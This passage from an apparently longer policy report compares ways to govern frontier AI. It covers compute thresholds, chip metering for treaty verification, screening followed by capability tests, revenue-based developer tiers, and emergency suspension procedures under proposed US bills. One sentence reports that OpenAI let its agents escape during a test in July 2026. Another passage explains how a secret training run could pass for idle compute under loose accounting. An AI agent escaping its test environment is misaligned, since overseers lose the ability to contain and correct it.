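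The main merit of Belfield's plan is that it uses physical goods where it can. Its compute threshold is weaker because it depends on the assumption that performance will keep requiring ever larger training runs. Belfield acknowledges this, and says the proposals would be much less attractive if training methods improved significantly or if developers learned to spread large runs across many sites. At the time, he expected the largest runs to grow to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. Sam McCandlish has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that capable models may not all come from runs of the size the agency would watch.

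Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a ceiling on training compute that hardware would help to enforce. They draw on the nuclear and chemical treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement. They accept that better methods will make any fixed ceiling obsolete, so an expert panel would revise it using a broad set of capability tests. The panel could lower the ceiling when a model reached a given capability level with less compute than before.

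This is a sensible use for imperfect tests, since an error would shift a general limit slightly instead of condemning one company's model. But under the resulting treaty, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller amounts of compute in ever more places, which the IAEA has never had to do with plutonium. Suppose the ceiling starts at 10^25 FLOP, a common figure in such proposals, and the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After one year the ceiling would be 5 × 10^24, and the software firm would break it by fine-tuning the bank's model with 8 × 10^24. After five years it would be about 3 × 10^23, and inspectors would have to watch a great many small companies.

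Verification is difficult too. Inspectors could try to account for computing as the IAEA accounts for plutonium, by comparing what a site's chips could have done with what its operator declares. A site with 100,000 chips like those in the example, working for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors could measure that total to within 1 percent, as at a plutonium plant, the typical error would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a secret run the size of the bank's base model would be obvious. If they had to rely on utilisation estimates that are typically off by 10 percent, the error would be about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a secret run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP could easily be mistaken for idle time.

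The accounts would therefore need meters on the chips, which Ansari rates as still requiring research. He cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips have them. H100 chips contain counters that track operations, but these are meant for debugging, and an operator could access them through the chip's control software. Software that recognises training from power use and network traffic has reached 95 percent accuracy, but in tests where nobody tried to disguise the work. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

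He also argues that a meter doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The IAEA applies this standard to its seals, and it makes the engineering more realistic. It also suits an agreement between governments, because they would usually rather know about a breach than assume that none can happen.

The chemical treaty may be a better guide than the nuclear one for data centres. As NACWC explains, the OPCW can inspect plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of certain organic chemicals that are not on any of the treaty's schedules. These plants are worth inspecting because some could switch to making something more dangerous, even if their current products are not weapons. The same reasoning could justify a register of large data centres with occasional inspections, which would need chip counts and power readings more than an exact FLOP total.

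Neither approach helps much once a developer has published a model's weights. The 1996 limit on computers at least applied to machines that somebody had to ship. The bank's base model is already on an unknown number of computers, and no treaty could get those copies recorded in anyone's accounts. An AI agency would have to inspect the training site and test the model before release, while the developer still held the only copy.

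## How can the tests be combined and kept up to date?

Few models can go through a serious test before release, because a good test takes experts, time and a purpose-built harness. Calculating training compute takes an afternoon, but a compute threshold misses dangerous models that needed little training. The usual proposal is to use compute to choose which models to test. Like Bommasani and colleagues and Pistillo and colleagues, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute should be used to identify models for closer scrutiny, but not to determine on its own which safeguards they need.

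### From a cheap screen to a scale of duties

The staged design starts with a screen that developers can apply themselves, such as training compute or the cost of the training run. The threshold is low so that it exempts only models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. The law presumes that duties apply to models above the threshold. The developer can rebut this presumption with a capability test, and the result determines how heavy the duties are.

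The presumption of coverage matters most when evidence is missing. A developer that refuses a test, or whose test goes wrong, stays covered, so the regulator never has to prove that a model it can't examine is dangerous. Someone other than the developer has to run the test, because the developer wants a low score.

Suppose the screen is 10^25 FLOP, which the bank's base model exceeds. Independent testers, using a harness as good as the software firm's, get the same 47 percent as in the earlier break-in test. Below 40 percent, the law might require only notice of later changes. From 40 to 60 percent, it might require secure weights and incident reports, and above 60 percent, an outside evaluation before each release. The base model would fall in the middle level. With only 30 tasks, the result could be one level too high or too low, but that is a smaller mistake than wrongly imposing every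 duty or none.

The EU AI Act has the screen and the presumption, but it doesn't scale the duties, because a general-purpose model is either in the systemic-risk class or outside it. However, the Commission can designate models below the threshold, so it can still bring in those the screen missed.

### What a low screen adds and what it costs

The invented population from the discussion of capability tests, with 20 dangerous models and 80 harmless ones, shows how the stages work together. The compute threshold there, which is the high screen in the table below, caught 12 of the dangerous models and 16 of the harmless ones. Suppose that a threshold ten times lower catches 19 dangerous models and 45 harmless ones. Testing one model on 200 tasks costs $1 million, and full duties cost a developer $10 million per model.

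| Design | Models tested | Models under full duties | Dangerous models missed (of 20) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High screen alone | 0 | 28 | 8 | $280 million |
| High screen, then test | 28 | 12 | 8 | $148 million |
| Low screen alone | 0 | 64 | 1 | $640 million |
| Low screen, then test | 64 | 19 | 1 | $254 million |
| Low screen, then test with weak elicitation | 64 | 1 or 2 | About 18 | About $80 million |
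| Test everything | 100 | 20 | Almost none | $300 million |

The low screen followed by a good test costs slightly less than the high screen alone and misses one dangerous model instead of eight. Testing every model looks competitive here only because there are so few. If 10,000 firms had also fine-tuned their own models, testing those would cost another $10 billion.

A dangerous model has to get past two checks to be caught, so their success rates multiply:

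share of dangerous models caught = share above the screen × share that the test detects

With good elicitation, the scheme catches 0.95 × almost 1, or about 95 percent, of the dangerous models. If the testers give the models poor tools, the test detects only about 8 percent of the dangerous ones and the whole scheme catches 7 or 8 percent, far fewer than the high screen alone. That row is also the cheapest in the table, so a legislature that judged the scheme by its cost would favor it. A false alarm has to get past both checks too, so the screen can be crude as long as the test is good.

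The savings depend on how heavy the duties are. If full duties cost $1 million per model instead of $10 million, the high screen alone would cost $28 million and the staged design $83 million. A law like SB 53, which mostly requires publication and reports, can therefore reasonably use compute alone, without a test. Embedded evaluators and waiting periods are expensive enough to justify testing first.

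### Triggers that attach to the developer

A law can also screen companies instead of models. California's SB 53 partly does this by classifying a frontier developer as "large" if its annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. Illinois uses the same revenue figure. Large developers must assess the risk from using their frontier models internally, and SB 53 requires them to send the state a summary every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

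In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed going further and deciding oversight by the characteristics of the company, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The case for this is strongest where the danger doesn't come from one released model. A company can misuse a model it never sells, lose its training methods to a spy, or let its agents escape during a test, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

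An entity trigger also covers every model a large company makes. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and nine others with 5 × 10^25 each. SB 53 requires a safety framework for the first model only, although some of the others may be more capable. A rule based on spending would cover all ten without anyone having to count operations. SB 53's whistleblower chapter already protects employees of a frontier developer who report catastrophic risks from any of its general-purpose models, whatever their size.

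The objection to financial thresholds is that a small firm with a dangerous model escapes oversight, but they can miss a large firm too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, added a revenue threshold to its definition of a frontier developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, complained that a laboratory with rich investors and no sales could then train frontier models without any obligations under the act.

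The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of that draft, addresses the complaint with three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish reports on its models and report incidents. A frontier developer is "large" if, over three years, it has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if, over the same period, it has more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion. Large developers need an annual audit, and very large ones must hire a licensed organisation to assess them continuously.

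Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would instead cover a company that trains models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic has told reporters that its draft AEGIS Act represents the framework's proposals.

| Invented developer | California, SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's framework |
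|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $10 billion revenue and $8 billion AI spending a year | Large | Very large | Covered |
| Start-up with rich investors: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $2 billion spending a year | Lowest tier | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Maker of the bank's base model, if that is its largest: 4 × 10^25 FLOP, $2 billion revenue, $1.2 billion spending a year | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
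| Specialist in break-in tools: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $20 million revenue, $60 million spending a year | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The start-up stays in the lowest tier under the FRONTIER Act because the bill requires both revenue and spending for a higher one. A company that spends $6 billion in three years remains there until it has $50 million in revenue. Anthropic's test avoids this by requiring either revenue or spending.

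None of the three covers the specialist. New abilities usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, so entity rules initially apply where the danger is. But as training methods improve, a firm with a much smaller computing budget can catch up within a few years, and a firm that can download a strong open-weight model may not have to wait at all. An entity trigger works well for governing how large companies behave, but it is a poor way to decide which models are dangerous, so a law that uses one still needs some means of covering dangerous models from small firms.

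### Who can move a line

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers be able to replace the measure as well as update its value. The EU AI Act comes closest to allowing this. The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure and add benchmarks or other indicators through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months.

The European Commission has been slow to use its power to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one. The dispute is partly about the threshold's purpose. The AI Act reserves the systemic-risk class for models that match the most advanced ones,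 and by that standard the threshold should rise as the leading models improve. But a model that can break into a hospital's computers doesn't lose that ability when a better model appears, so a threshold based on danger should stay where it is or fall.

If the systemic-risk threshold were raised to 10^26, the bank's base model would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, although the model itself hadn't changed. The change would also affect the software firm, which doesn't know how much compute the original training took. If the Commission left the rest of its guidelines alone, the firm's limit would drop from a third of 10^25 to a third of 10^23. The firm would still count as a provider, but it would have documentation duties instead of the heavier duties for models with systemic risk.

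California gives its officials less power. The Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the Legislature can make them. The review has to consider federal and international definitions, whether companies can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill from July 2025 would have let the Attorney General redefine the covered developers by regulation, but adding poorer companies or ones well behind the frontier would still have taken a new law.

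Two federal bills would restrict how their coverage can be updated. In a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act as introduced lets a Commerce official adjust its compute and money thresholds by regulation, but only upward. The official must aim to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and must take account of more efficient training methods, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the compute needed halves every year, as assumed earlier, a dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 by the first scheduled review, after two years, and the official could not lower the threshold in response.

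An upward-only rule protects small firms, because no regulator can bring them under oversight without a vote in Congress. Predictability matters to developers because they commit chips and money months before a run starts. But the same bill has a provision that offers predictability with fewer drawbacks than fixing the direction of change. A new threshold takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations. The bank's base model took 58 days to train, so six months would be enough for most developers to finish a run of that size or change their plans. With that much notice, the threshold could safely move in either direction.

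### Who decides, and how a developer can object

Revising the tests affects everyone at once, while a decision about one model can keep that model off the market. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Several bills would replace such informal decisions with a procedure.

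| Scheme | Who decides | Effect while the dispute lasts | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Heavier duties apply | Arguments to the Commission, a request for reassessment after six months, the EU courts |
| Executive Order 14409 | Director of the NSA, by a classified test | None required, since the scheme is voluntary | No appeal |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Secretary of Commerce | The model can be stopped at once | A hearing in the department, then a federal court in Washington |
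| Draft AEGIS Act | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | The model stays available until the judge acts | In the court case itself |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and can come without warning if the risk is too urgent to wait. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide the case. At the hearing, the government must show adequate evidence for the order. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings.

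Courts cannot review the order until it is final, except on constitutional claims. Commerce's export order kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, and a dispute that short could end before a judge reviews it. The developer's faster remedy is to fix the problem. The order must describe any corrective action that would remove the risk, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift the order.

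The draft AEGIS Act would require a court's approval before the government could halt a model. CNA reports that evaluators who find an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask the court for an order. This protects developers from badly reasoned orders, but it leaves a dangerous model running while lawyers prepare the case. Anthropic's framework mentions a compromise for urgent cases, a temporary restriction that would lapse if a court didn't uphold it in time. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft also lists fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act, including biological weapons but not chemical or nuclear ones.

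The FRONTIER Act's emergency power still depends on compute, since it can stop only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, a protection that smaller models don't get. If Fable 5 was one of the Anthropic models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, Commerce could have sent the same letter under the bill. Even for a larger model, the government could argue that the fear of foreign military use, its stated reason in June, is a different ground.

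An order would cover a model's descendants better than most existing rules do. By default, it covers versions fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and new models trained largely on the original's outputs, as in distillation. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A stranger who had already downloaded the weights, as the software firm did, would probably be free to keep using them.

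None of these bills is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious ones: a revised FRONTIER Act, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, and the MONITOR Act, which would require every advanced model to be approved before release. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden much of SB 53. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), expects an "uphill battle", partly because President Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back.

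The FRONTIER Act as introduced would require the Secretary to give the developer all the information behind the order at the hearing, whereas a developer would not see the evidence against its model after a classified determination. Before making its finding, the department would have to apply any methods the Secretary has published for judging the risk, but the emergency provisions don't require the Secretary to publish any.
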